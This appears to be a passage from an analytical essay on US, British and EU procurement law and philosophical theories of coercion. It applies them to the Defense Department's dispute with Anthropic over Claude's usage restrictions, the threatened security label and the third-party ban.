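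The rest of *NFIB* concerned threats to withdraw money. Congress had offered states funds to extend Medicaid, a health programme for people on low incomes. A state that declined could lose its existing Medicaid funds, which typically made up more than 10% of its budget. Seven justices held that this left states no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), by contrast, the Court had allowed Congress to withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. That was less than 0.5% of South Dakota's budget.

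AI companies can't rely directly on the Medicaid ruling, because it protects states as separate governments. But its reasoning suggests why the size of a threatened loss matters, and why threatening to take away existing funding is different from refusing new funding.

Lawmakers can also use taxes to target critics without naming them. In 1934 Louisiana, then dominated by Senator Huey Long, taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers with a weekly circulation above 20,000. Thirteen newspapers had to pay, and nearly all of them opposed him. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936). A tax on developers with more than $500 million in revenue would not be suspect simply because few companies had to pay it. A court would look more closely if lawmakers had chosen the threshold to tax one outspoken company and spare its rivals.

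Congress has also barred the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members from asking the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), even indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Under the same law, 26 U.S.C. § 7217, an IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general. Violations carry up to five years in prison. The ban covers the Secretary of Defense, so Hegseth would have risked prosecution if he had asked for an audit of Anthropic. No equivalent criminal law barred him from publicly calling for contractors to drop the company.

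### A law that names one supplier

Legislatures usually write regulations and taxes for a class of companies, but they can name a single company if their purpose is not to punish it. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish an identifiable person without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom members of Congress considered subversive.

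Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus company, made the same argument after Congress barred federal agencies from using its products. The D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Because the law named Kaspersky, the court assumed it was specific enough and asked whether the ban was a punishment. It found that Congress had good reason to worry that the Russian government could exploit software with such deep access to federal computers, and that removing the software dealt with that risk. Congress did not have to show that Kaspersky had done anything wrong, or choose the mildest measure that might have worked.

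The cost to Kaspersky was also limited. It could still sell to everyone else in the United States, and federal licences had brought in only about $54,000, or 0.03% of its American sales. The court did not equate losing one customer, even a prominent one, with being barred from a profession.

Congress could therefore probably pass a law that kept Claude out of military systems, if it had evidence of a security risk. The evidence would have to be better than Michael's memorandum, because hostile comments about a company's politics would support the claim that Congress meant to punish it. A law that repeated Hegseth's third-party ban would be much more likely to be struck down, because it would cut the company off from thousands of private customers and the government would struggle to explain how that protected its own computers. The bill of attainder rule applies to legislation, so it would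 not have helped Anthropic much against orders from the president and a cabinet secretary.

In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States, under rules on technology from foreign adversaries. The company could operate there without federal agencies as customers, but it closed its American business after the order.

| | Purchase | Production order | Regulation | Tax |
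|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | The power to contract, within procurement law | Mainly Title I of the Defense Production Act | A statute, or rules made under one | A tax statute; only Congress can levy federal taxes |
| Whom it binds | A supplier that signs | Any company able to fill the order | Everyone who meets the legal description | Everyone who owes the tax under the statute |
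| Whether the company can leave | Yes, by not bidding or when the contract ends | Only on limited grounds, such as not supplying the item | By leaving the market or staying outside the description | By ending the taxed activity, though past debts remain |
| Process owed | Competition rules for most awards; notice and a chance to reply before a formal ban, with exceptions for urgency | Little beforehand; the company can request an exception but normally has to comply meanwhile | A public lawmaking process, then proof of a violation | A public lawmaking process, then notice and a chance to dispute the bill |
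| Main remedy | Payment for work done, a bid protest, or an injunction against retaliation | The contract price, and a court challenge to an unauthorised order | A court challenge to the rule, or a defence against the penalty | A Tax Court case or a refund claim; courts rarely block collection |

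## Limits on the state as buyer in Britain and the European Union

British courts limit public bodies as buyers mainly by examining officials' purposes, while European Union law relies more on a fixed list of reasons for excluding a company. Under either system, a defence ministry can reject an AI supplier whose terms don't meet its needs, but it would struggle to justify a general ban on that supplier.

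### A rugby club and an oil company

In spring 1984 England's rugby team picked three Leicester players for a tour of South Africa, then under apartheid. Leicester City Council opposed sporting links with the country, and about a quarter of the city's people were of Asian or Afro-Caribbean origin. Hutchinson and Jones (1988), in *Wheeler-Dealing*, describe how the council told the players' club to condemn the tour and urge the players not to go. The club condemned apartheid but thought a total sporting boycott would strengthen it, and had no power to keep amateur players at home. After the tour, the council banned the club for twelve months from a recreation ground that its second team used.

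The council relied on the Race Relations Act 1976, which required councils to promote good relations between racial groups. Two lower courts accepted this, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the club in *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985). Lord Roskill held that the council could consider race relations when managing its land and try to persuade the club, but had gone too far by using "illegitimate pressure coupled with the threat of sanctions". Lord Templeman objected that the council was punishing a club that had done nothing wrong.

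Hutchinson and Jones complain that Roskill hardly explained why the ban was unreasonable, and that such a loose test lets judges enforce their own politics. Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting in the court below, had offered a firmer basis for ruling against the ban. He reasoned that when Parliament gives officials a general power, it does not normally mean them to use it against people for their lawful opinions. The House of Lords did not adopt this reasoning, which is close to the American rule against unconstitutional conditions.

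*Wheeler* was about the use of land. Three years later, in *R v Lewisham Council, ex parte Shell* (1988), a court applied similar reasoning to purchases. The London borough of Lewisham had stopped buying Shell's products because the Shell group did business in South Africa. Like the council in *Wheeler*, it cited the Race Relations Act. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Lewisham LBC, ex parte Shell UK Ltd*, a summary for law students, the court did not find the boycott irrational but held it unlawful because the council wanted to press Shell to leave South Africa. Improving race relations in Lewisham would have been a proper aim, but the council had mixed it with an improper one that strongly influenced the decision.

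The nearest American parallel is *Gould*, in which Wisconsin used its purchases to punish breaches of labour law. The US Supreme Court objected that the state was interfering with a federal scheme, whereas the English court objected to the council's purpose.

*Shell* would not stop a ministry from rejecting an AI model over a licence that forbids a use the ministry needs, because the ministry would be choosing a product. It would look much more like Lewisham's boycott if the ministry also stopped buying the company's translation software until the company lifted its weapons restriction for every customer in the world.

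### Refusing to renew as punishment

The same principle can apply when a public body declines to renew a contract. Joanna Trafford, a solicitor, rented an office in a business centre owned by Blackpool Council. Her firm brought injury claims against the council, mostly for people who had tripped, and the number rose from 18 in 2011 to 113 in 2012. The council refused her a new lease. Weightmans' *An improper purpose* reports that the judge in *Trafford v Blackpool Borough Council* (2014) cancelled the decision because the council's main purpose was to punish the firm and warn other local solicitors.

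Trafford had no right to a new lease, just as the Texas teacher in *Perry v. Sindermann* had no right to another year's work. Trafford didn't need a free speech claim, because the improper purpose was enough. A supplier that lost work for criticising ministers could also cite the Human Rights Act 1998, which requires public bodies to respect freedom of expression.

Ministries are harder to challenge this way than councils. A council gets its powers from statutes, so a court can ask what purpose Parliament meant each power to serve. Central government can usually make contracts without a specific statute, and courts often treat its purchases as private business. In *R v Lord Chancellor, ex parte Hibbit and Saunders* (1993), a firm of court reporters lost its contract after a tender that the judges thought unfair, but they refused to review the decision because they saw it as commercial. The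 judge in *Trafford* had to find a "sufficient public law element" before he could rule for the claimant, and he relied partly on the special nature of the business centre.

Parliament has also restricted councils directly. In October 1985 a minister, William Waldegrave, told the House of Commons that *Wheeler* had made the government reconsider whether it needed a law against political misuse of council contracts (Hansard, 1985). Parliament nevertheless passed the Local Government Act 1988, which forbids councils to consider certain "non-commercial" matters when they award contracts, including a company's political affiliations and the countries where it does business. The Act does not bind the Ministry of Defence.

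Councils may still express political opinions. In 2014 Leicester's council passed a motion for a boycott of goods from Israeli settlements, which campaigners challenged and lost. The trial court did not think the 1988 Act applied to a non-binding resolution (Goudie 2016, *PSED*).

### Exclusion and debarment in Britain

The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, sets out when a public body may exclude a company from a competition. Some grounds are mandatory, such as convictions for fraud or bribery. Others are discretionary, including insolvency, professional misconduct, serious breach of a public contract, and poor performance that the supplier failed to correct when given the chance. Officials must ignore most events they have known about for more than five years, or more than three years for misconduct and breach.

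The list does not include criticising the government or offering unwelcome terms. A hostile ministry might argue that a supplier's press campaign fell under the ground for "unduly influencing" a purchasing decision. But it would also have to conclude that the supplier had acted improperly and gained an unfair advantage in winning a contract, which seems implausible when the supplier is losing one.

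National security is the more likely ground. A public body may exclude a supplier that it determines "poses a threat to the national security of the United Kingdom". Fieldfisher's *Supplier exclusion and debarment under the Procurement Act* points out that the Act does not define national security, which leaves officials broad discretion.

The UK Government's *Guidance* (2025) narrows this by treating a supplier as a potential threat only if four conditions hold. The supplier must be based in a foreign jurisdiction, or a foreign state must own, control or influence it; that jurisdiction or state must be known to seek to harm British security; the supplier's type of product must lend itself to exploitation; and the supplier must serve sensitive customers. An independent American or French AI company would not meet the second condition, however restrictive its terms. The guidance is therefore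 much closer to Judge Lin's reading of § 3252 than to the D.C. Circuit's reading of § 4713. It is not law, so ministers could depart from it, but British courts expect officials to follow their published policies unless they have a good reason not to. The government updated the guidance on 24 June 2026 to explain how officials decide these cases and to reduce legal risk, according to CIS's *Procurement Act 2023. Guidance*.

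Before deciding that a supplier is a threat, officials must notify it and give it a reasonable opportunity to respond with evidence. They should then consider whether security controls or changes to the contract would deal with the risk. Most public bodies also need a Cabinet Office minister's agreement, which can take around two months. Government departments don't, so the Ministry of Defence can decide alone, though under the guidance it should work closely with the Cabinet Office's security unit. The government doesn't expect to publish most security exclusions, so an excluded supplier may avoid much of the reputational damage that Anthropic complained of.

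An exclusion covers one competition, but a minister can go further and put a company on a public debarment list after an investigation in which the company can respond. If the company is listed on the mandatory security ground, the *Procurement Act 2023* limits the debarment to contracts of a particular description, such as a type of goods or a location. Before the minister adds its name, the company has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. It can also appeal, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law.

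All these protections have a large gap. Ministries can exempt a contract from the Act when national security requires it, and some defence contracts are exempt anyway. The rules on exclusion and debarment do not apply to exempt contracts.

### The European Union's list

Article 57 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, requires public buyers to exclude companies convicted of crimes such as corruption, fraud, terrorist offences and human trafficking. It also allows them to exclude companies for other reasons, including grave professional misconduct, serious failures under an earlier public contract, and attempts to unduly influence the buyer's decision.

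National governments have little room to add to the list of grounds for excluding bidders. Greece had barred construction companies linked to media owners from public works contracts, because it feared that they would use newspapers and television to win contracts. In *Michaniki* (2008), decided under an earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive's list of grounds relating to a company's professional qualities was exhaustive. A state could add other grounds to protect equal treatment and transparency, but only if they were proportionate. The Court rejected the Greek rule because it gave companies no chance to show that their media links posed no real danger.

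The Court also requires buyers to look at what a company did. The Polish post office had rejected bidders, as Polish law then required, because it had cancelled an earlier contract with one of them. In *Forposta* (2012) the Court ruled against this automatic exclusion. It held that grave misconduct normally means wrongful intent or fairly serious negligence, and that the buyer has to assess each case. An AI developer that openly keeps to its licence terms would be hard to fit into that definition.

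Even a company that has done something seriously wrong can become eligible for contracts again through "self-cleaning". It must show that it has paid or promised compensation, cooperated with investigators, and changed its staff or procedures to prevent a repeat. If the buyer finds this sufficient, it may not exclude the company, unless a court has separately barred the company for a set period. Self-cleaning makes little sense for a usage restriction, because the only thing the supplier could remedy is the restriction itself. This suggests that the buyer has a commercial disagreement with the supplier and no real doubt about its reliability.

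The directive also requires conditions and award criteria to relate to the contract, and its preamble rules out criteria about "general corporate policy". A buyer may therefore ask what a model can do for it, but may not reward a bidder for supporting autonomous weapons in general.

### Defence contracts and essential security

Defence ministries often buy under a separate law, Directive 2009/81/EC, which covers military equipment and sensitive security purchases. It lets them exclude a company that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State", and they may rely on secret intelligence to judge this. According to the preamble, the risk can come from features of the product as well as from who owns the company.

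A ministry could cite this against a model trained to refuse certain strikes, much as Judge Katsas relied on Anthropic's training of Claude. Its case would be weaker if the supplier's contract forbade those strikes but the supplier could not stop the model from carrying them out. The directive has no express self-cleaning clause, but it lets rejected bidders go to a national court or review body. Buyers generally have to wait at least ten days before signing, to allow time for a challenge.

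Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets governments go further and ignore the purchasing rules when they consider this necessary to protect essential security interests connected with arms and war material. The Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly. In *InsTiimi* (2012), the Finnish military had bought a turntable for electromagnetic measurements without an EU-wide competition. The Court held that equipment with similar civilian uses qualifies only if it was designed or substantially modified specifically for military use. On that reasoning, an ordinary commercial chatbot would not qualify, but a version rebuilt for targeting might.

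In practice governments publish few of their defence purchases, and a supplier can't easily challenge a competition it doesn't know about. IRIS (2026), a French research institute, reports that about 8.5% of defence contracts appeared in the EU's tender journal in 2011–2015, and that the average has since risen only to 11.71%.

### Changes proposed in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the three main purchasing directives, including 2014/24, with one regulation that would apply directly in every member state (Jones Day's *Commission proposes EU Public Procurement Act*). A leaked draft of the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* would allow, and in some cases require, buyers to respond to "harmful strategic dependencies" and supply disruption. A government could apply those words to an AI company that might withhold its next model. The draft leaves defence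 contracts under the 2009 directive.

That directive is changing too. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to boost EU defence industry and readiness*, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal in June on simpler defence purchasing, which still needed formal adoption. CMS's *Simplified procurement rules for defence and security procurement* (2026) reports that the Commission's original proposal would have doubled the contract values at which the directive starts to apply to goods and services. The Commission also planned to propose a complete rewrite of the directive in the third quarter of 2026. National governments will probably not apply the rewritten version until around 2029 or 2030, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU defence procurement reform*.

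### Dropping a supplier that bans autonomous weapons

Suppose a defence ministry uses a company's model to analyse drone footage. The company forbids its use in autonomous weapons, and the ministry wants a supplier that doesn't.

At the tender stage, the ministry can require a licence for any lawful military use. If a supplier's bid keeps its usage restriction, it fails to meet the requirement, and the ministry can reject it without an exclusion ground in either system. The requirement must suit the contract, so it is easy to defend for software that will control drones but much harder for software that translates maintenance manuals.

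A ministry that has agreed to a usage restriction can't later treat it as a breach of contract. To end the contract early, a British ministry would normally use a break clause, which the Ministry of Defence's standard conditions provide. If it ended the contract without one, it might owe the supplier its lost profit. French law gives public buyers a general right to end contracts in the public interest, with compensation that can include lost profit unless the contract limits it. A French ministry can also change some terms unilaterally, but not so far as to upset the balance of the contract.

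If the ministry persuades the company to drop the restriction, it may have to hold a new competition, because British and EU law can both require one when a contract changes substantially. A rival that stayed out because it could not match the original terms might complain that the ministry had changed them after choosing a winner.

Afterwards, the company can bid again. Whether the ministry may exclude it depends on what it has done.

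| What the supplier did | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the ministry in the press | No ground | No ground |
| Refused to drop the restriction | No ground under the current guidance | Probably no ground |
| Secretly disabled a model in use | Serious breach of contract, if it led to termination, damages or a settlement | Grave professional misconduct |
| Came under a hostile state's control | National security ground | Lack of reliability, under the defence directive |

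If the supplier's model is part of another contractor's product, the British rules require the ministry to give that contractor a chance to replace the supplier before the ministry ends the contract on security grounds. The ministry has no power under these rules to tell the contractor what to use in its private business.

### Could Anthropic's dispute happen in Europe?

Constantin argues that such a dispute could not take the same form in the EU, because the EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems. A European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

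This is true of the AI Act, but procurement law gives rejected bidders a way to complain, and European governments do formally name suppliers as security risks. In October 2022 Britain issued a designation notice against Huawei and ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Sweden's telecoms regulator had barred Huawei from new 5G networks in 2020, and Huawei challenged the ban in court and lost. Like Hegseth's third-party ban, both measures controlled what private companies bought. Unlike his order, they rested on statutes, covered only telecoms networks and arose from concern about a foreign state.

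The EU may soon have a broader power of this kind. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act with grounds for excluding "high-risk suppliers" from public contracts, according to a list published by the Austrian Ministry of Justice.

A European government would find it hard to copy the February measures against a domestic AI company. It would need a statute to impose the third-party ban, and it could exclude the company from civilian contracts only for a reason connected with each one. It could more easily leave the company out of exempt defence contracts without announcing anything. The company would then keep its reputation and other customers, but might never find out why it had lost the work and would have little evidence of an improper purpose to show a court.

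## What makes a threat to stop buying coercive

Buyers often put pressure on sellers. A supermarket that tells a dairy to cut its price or lose the order is making a kind of threat, but few people would object to it or compare it to a robber's. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Philosophers disagree about which threats count and whether coercion has to be wrong.

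Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February combined three proposals that are easier to judge separately:

- Accept "all lawful uses", or we will buy elsewhere.
- Accept, or we will label you a security risk and cut off your customers.
- Accept, or we will order you to supply the model on our terms.

### Nozick's baseline

The modern debate began with "Coercion" (1969) by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He compared the consequences of a proposal with a baseline, which is what would have happened to the person without the proposal. A threat makes people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept and leaves them at the baseline if they refuse. Nozick thought threats can coerce people but offers normally can't.

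Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to beat him the next morning if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, which is his usual beating, but a threat compared with what the owner owes him, which is not to beat him at all. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient would prefer, so he calls the proposal a threat.

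Sometimes the recipient prefers the expected course of events. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* describes another of Nozick's cases, in which a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 one day demands a disagreeable favour as well. The dealer doesn't owe the addict any drugs, but the addict would rather have the usual deal, so the new demand is a threat.

The Department's proposal to buy elsewhere has the same structure. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic could reasonably expect the Department to keep using Claude under the two restrictions, perhaps until the agreement ended in July 2027. The Department did not owe Anthropic this business, but Anthropic would have preferred to keep it. On Nozick's account, the demand for new terms was therefore a threat, though the same demand to a company bidding for its first contract would be an offer.

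This is an odd result, since the Department may only have changed its mind about what it wanted to buy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar objection, according to the lecture handout *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, but he is making a worse offer, not a threat. If Frankfurt is right, a customer's new requirements aren't threats just because the supplier was used to the old ones.

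The proposal to label Anthropic and cut off its customers is a threat on either baseline. The company did not expect this, and the government owes companies honest findings and lawful orders. The production order is harder to classify. Anthropic had no reason to expect one, but someone who thinks companies owe their country supplies in wartime could say the order would only make Anthropic do its duty. Nozick would still call the proposed order a threat, because Anthropic would prefer to be left alone.

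So under Nozick's account, all three proposals are threats, at least to an existing supplier. The account doesn't explain why the proposal to buy elsewhere seems so much less objectionable than the other two.

### Wertheimer's two questions

Alan Wertheimer, another American philosopher, tried to explain such differences in his book *Coercion* (1987). On his account, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and leaves them no reasonable alternative to accepting it. By this test, an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" is not coercing the employee, however badly the employee needs the money, because the threat is not wrongful.

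Kiener puts the part about alternatives in more moral terms, asking whether the victim is entitled to give in. You may damage a car if someone threatens to cut off your arm unless you do, but you may not kill a person to stop someone from trampling your flowers.

The proposal to buy elsewhere was not coercive on this test, because a customer does no wrong by refusing terms that don't suit it. The threatened label and customer ban were wrongful if the government lacked evidence of a risk and authority for the ban. It is less clear that Anthropic lacked a reasonable alternative, because it could refuse and sue, though suing has removed only some of the measures.

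Suppose Amodei had signed just before the deadline, and the Department had then used Claude to profile millions of Americans. Anthropic might say it had no choice. Losing one contract would be a poor excuse for helping with something it considered seriously wrong. A threat to most of its business would be a better one, though many people would still think it should have refused.

A threat may therefore be wrong without excusing the person who gives in to it. For this reason, Berman argues in *The Normative Functions of Coercion Claims* (2002) that coercion has no single definition. The pressure needed to condemn the person making the threat may differ from the pressure needed to excuse the victim or cancel a contract the victim signed.

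Most theorists also think that a threat must succeed to count as coercion. On that view, the Department threatened Anthropic but did not coerce it, because Anthropic never accepted the clause. But Hegseth's ban may have coerced some of Anthropic's customers, even though they had no part in the dispute. A parts maker that depends on military business can't reasonably give it up to keep a chatbot, and it does little wrong by switching to a rival. If it switched because of a ban that Hegseth had no authority to impose, its case meets both parts of Wertheimer's test.

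With the production order, the Department would have obtained Claude whether or not Anthropic agreed, so Anthropic had no real alternative. Whether it was coerced depends on whether the order would have been wrongful. The law professor Einer Elhauge sets such cases aside in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, because a government that may lawfully compel an action does not need anyone's agreement to it. The argument then has to be about the government's power to compel, including whether that power lets officials rewrite a supplier's terms.

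### Hale and ordinary bargaining

Wertheimer's account assumes that people can recognise a wrongful proposal before they decide whether it is coercive. The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale had already attacked this approach in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He argued that people reason in a circle when they call pressure coercive because it is wrong and then condemn it because it is coercive. He preferred to use the word without moral judgment.

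Hale's first example was a bag of peanuts. The law forbids you to eat them without the owner's consent, so you pay the owner five cents to lift the ban. A factory owner has the same kind of power on a larger scale. Workers need money for food, and the law keeps them from using the owner's machines or taking anyone's food, so they accept the owner's terms. But they can also hurt the owner by withholding their labour, and this "counter-coercion" raises their wages. Hale concluded that incomes depend on how much pressure each side can apply.

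On this view, each side coerces the other in an ordinary sale of AI. The Department can withhold its money, and Anthropic can withhold Claude because the law stops the Department from copying it. By this reasoning, Trump and Hegseth were right that Anthropic was applying pressure, but the Department was too. Hale wrote that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it", so neither fact shows who behaved badly.

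The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects in *Are Markets Coercive?* that Hale's reasoning counts too much as coercion. The law also protects people's control over their own bodies, so by the same reasoning a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who needs it. If nearly every refusal is coercion, calling a refusal coercive doesn't help anyone choose between the three proposals.

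Hale's argument is still useful for examining where each side gets its power. Ordinary property and contract law lets both the Department and Anthropic refuse to deal, but only the government can issue an official security finding or a production order. Hale thought the law already distributed power between buyers and sellers, so he would have asked what good the new distribution did rather than opposing these powers just because they were coercive.

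His charge of circularity is weaker against a careful version of Wertheimer's test, because anyone can ask whether a security finding is true, or whether a statute authorises an order, without first deciding whether the finding or the order is coercive.

### Berman and the reason for saying no

*Coercion, Compulsion, and the ACA* (Berman, 2012) separates two ideas that judges often confuse. Coercion is wrongful pressure that one party applies to another. Compulsion is having no realistic choice, which may be nobody's fault. In Berman's example, a law student with large debts has only one job offer, from a firm with clients she finds objectionable. She is compelled to take the job, but the firm has not coerced her.

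In another example, a thug threatens a man with moderate violence, and the man hands over a briefcase containing his family's savings. This is coercion, even though the man should have resisted or run.

A threat is usually wrongful because carrying it out would be wrongful. Berman adds that an act may be wrongful because of its purpose, even if it only withholds a benefit that nobody was owed. His example is the threat to take existing Medicaid funds from states that refused to expand the programme. He agrees that the states had no realistic choice but does not think this was enough to make the threat coercive. He objects that the government would have withdrawn money for disabled patients because a state had declined to cover a different group. He can see no reason for this except to punish the state for a decision it was entitled to make.

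The proposal to buy elsewhere passes Berman's test if the Department wants a model without restrictions. That becomes doubtful if officials refuse to let Claude check travel expenses because Anthropic won't allow it to control weapons. The Department could answer that a single standard contract is cheaper to manage, or that staff may move the software to other work. The refusal is ordinary purchasing if that is the real reason, but it is punishment if officials want to make an example of the company, even if the expenses contract is tiny.

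In a follow-up post, *More on Unconstitutional Conditions and the ACA*, Berman (2012) denied reviving the idea that government may never pay people to give up a right. The Department may therefore pay Anthropic for broader permission to use Claude, but it may not withhold payment to punish Anthropic for exercising a right. Both courts found it difficult to tell whether officials meant to buy broader permission or to punish Anthropic.

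Elhauge offers a more practical test, which separates contrived threats from uncontrived warnings by asking whether the person making the threat would have done the threatened act even if bargaining had been impossible. The Department could plausibly have bought another model anyway, so Hegseth's threat to stop buying from Anthropic was largely a warning. His threat to apply the security label looks contrived, because he offered to withhold the label in exchange for a signature.

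In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson objects to Berman's view that a threat gets its wrongness from the threatened act. A bluffer does not intend to carry out the act but still does wrong, and in a different way from someone who falsely warns of another danger. Even if Hegseth never meant to order Anthropic to supply Claude, his threat would have been worse than falsely telling Amodei that Congress was about to require it, because he would have presented himself as ready to do the harm. A bluff can therefore be a serious misuse of office even if the government quietly drops the threat, as it apparently did with the production order.

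### Theories about government benefits

A government contract raises a further problem, because the government can often refuse a benefit to everyone. In 1892 Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, rejected the claim of a policeman fired for his political activities, writing that the man might have a right to talk politics but had "no constitutional right to be a policeman".

Baker's *The Prices of Rights* describes the general argument behind this remark, which is that the government's greater power to refuse a benefit altogether must include the lesser power to grant it on conditions. Critics answer that a conditional refusal is a different kind of act. A city that dismisses only the officers who criticize it penalizes criticism, which it would not do by closing its police force and treating every officer alike.

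Kreimer's *Allocational Sanctions* (1984) uses three baselines to distinguish penalties from offers. The first, history, is what the person had before. The second, equality, is how the government treats comparable people who don't exercise the right in question. The third, prediction, is what the government would do if it could not attach the condition.

These baselines give conflicting results for the proposal to buy elsewhere. Anthropic had supplied Claude under its restrictions since 2024, so losing that business looks like a penalty when judged by history. Judged by equality, the Department has the stronger case, because it was demanding the same clause from every AI supplier. Prediction gives no clear result, because Hegseth had praised Claude, which suggests that the Department would have kept buying it even if officials had been unable to demand new terms, but he also said that he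 had plenty of other suppliers.

The label and the customer ban look coercive under all three baselines. Anthropic had not faced either before, its rivals did not face them, and officials would probably not have imposed them without the dispute over terms. The production order again gives a mixed result. It would have been a new burden on Anthropic and not on its rivals, but if the Department urgently needed Claude, it might have ordered Anthropic to supply it without making a proposal first.

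In *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Distribution of Liberty*, a 1989 essay restating her longer article *Unconstitutional Conditions*, Sullivan thinks this search for a baseline is hopeless because the government may usually change or withdraw a benefit as it likes, so nobody can say what a recipient should have expected. She also thinks coercion is too narrow a concern. A tax break for Republicans who become Democrats would coerce nobody, but it would help a Democratic government weaken its opponents.

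Sullivan looks instead at how a condition redistributes power. On her account, constitutional rights protect a private sphere that limits the state, require the government to treat people with different views evenly, and prevent a class system in which people who depend on the state have fewer rights than everyone else.

Her theory concerns constitutional rights, so it fits pressure on Anthropic's public criticism better than pressure on its contract terms. If officials bought only from companies that praised them, every supplier would have a reason to keep quiet, and those with few private customers would have the strongest reason. An "all lawful uses" clause still lets a supplier criticize the government. The clause weakens one private check on the government, which is a reason to debate it but doesn't prove that the demand was coercive.

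### Where the accounts agree

| Account | Buy elsewhere | Label the company and cut off its customers | Order it to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Threat to an existing supplier, offer to a new one | Threat | Threat |
| Wertheimer | Not coercive | Wrongful, and coercive if there is no reasonable alternative | Coercive if the order would be wrongful |
| Hale | Mutual coercion | Coercion, using a power only the state has | Coercion, using a power only the state has |
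| Berman | Coercive only if meant as punishment | Coercive | Coercive if the order would be wrongful |
| Kreimer | Baselines conflict | Penalty on all three baselines | Baselines conflict |
| Sullivan | Depends on how it affects rights and state power | Objectionable if it suppresses dissent | A direct command, so largely outside her theory |

Supporters of the accounts agree most about the label and the customer ban. They could still disagree about the facts, since a well-founded security warning would not be wrongful. But even a real risk to military systems would not have given Hegseth authority over private purchases.

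The disagreement over buying elsewhere is mostly about whether a supplier can acquire a claim to business it has come to expect. A long relationship may entitle the supplier to advance notice, or to payment for work it has begun, but it doesn't oblige the customer to keep wanting the same product. Wertheimer and Berman therefore give the better answer here.

The disagreement over the production order is partly about whether coercion is wrong by definition. On some accounts, a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone but doing nothing wrong. A lawful production order in a genuine emergency could be described the same way. The more important question is whether the emergency and the law justify the order.

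### Two hundred million dollars or several billion

Anthropic's agreement with the Department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The company estimated that the wider measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 30 times the agreement's full annual value.

This comparison is rough because the Department also used Claude through other companies, and Anthropic would have lost some of that revenue even if the Department had simply bought elsewhere.

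On Berman's account, the size of a company's loss shows how much pressure it was under, but not whether the pressure was wrongful. A small company may close after losing its largest customer even if the customer did nothing wrong. The source of the loss is more informative, because a customer that leaves takes away only what it would have spent, directly or through its contractors. Any further loss has to come from other people's decisions, and in Anthropic's case the government had tried to control some of those decisions.

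The larger threat also leaves a company less able to refuse. Its managers might give up $100 million a year to keep a restriction they believe in, but losing billions would be much harder to justify to employees and investors.

### When the state is the main buyer

Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. The commercial AI market is not one, but the markets for some military products come close. Suppose a general AI company gets 2% of its revenue from the Department and a company that makes targeting software gets 90%. The Department asks both to drop a ban on autonomous strikes. The general AI company can refuse and carry on, but the targeting company would probably have to close if it refused.

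On Berman's account, the targeting company is compelled but not coerced, like the law student with one job offer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg would more readily call the proposal coercive. In Feinberg's example, reported by Kiener, a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. The millionaire did not cause her situation, but he uses it to leave her no acceptable choice. Losing a business is much less serious than losing a child, so the comparison supports only a weaker complaint against the Department.

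The philosopher David Zimmerman asks whether the person making an offer is also keeping the other person from something better. An employer who offers low wages coerces workers if he also stops them from finding jobs elsewhere. A government can be in this position with weapons makers, because it buys their products and also decides whether they may export them. It may have good reasons to refuse an export licence. But if it refuses one in order to make a company accept its contract terms, it is making the company more dependent on its business and then exploiting that dependence.

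Hegseth's third-party ban would have done something similar to Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse the Department because it had many private customers and could afford to lose the Department's business. Hegseth tried to remove those alternatives by ordering military contractors to stop dealing with the company.

Sullivan gives another reason to worry about dominant buyers. The more a government displaces private providers or customers, the more its conditions affect what everyone can do. If nearly all the money for targeting software comes from one department, a standard clause in its contracts may determine whether anyone develops a version with restrictions. This doesn't give suppliers a right to the department's business, but it strengthens the case for making the department explain its terms publicly and give suppliers time to adjust.

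### When the supplier is hard to replace

A seller can also have bargaining power if the buyer depends on it. Hale measured a worker's bargaining power by how much production would fall if the worker left and the next available person took over. By that measure, Anthropic's power depended on how much better Claude was than the next model and how long the Department needed to switch. That power was large in February 2026 but was mostly gone by September, after the Department had moved most of its classified work to other models.

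A supplier can misuse this kind of power. Suppose Anthropic had told the Department to accept a new restriction within a day or lose Claude in the middle of an operation. Losing Claude would have left the Department worse off than it expected to be and, if the contract promised continued service, worse off than it was entitled to be. With no replacement ready, the Department would also have had no reasonable alternative to accepting, so Wertheimer's test would count against Anthropic.

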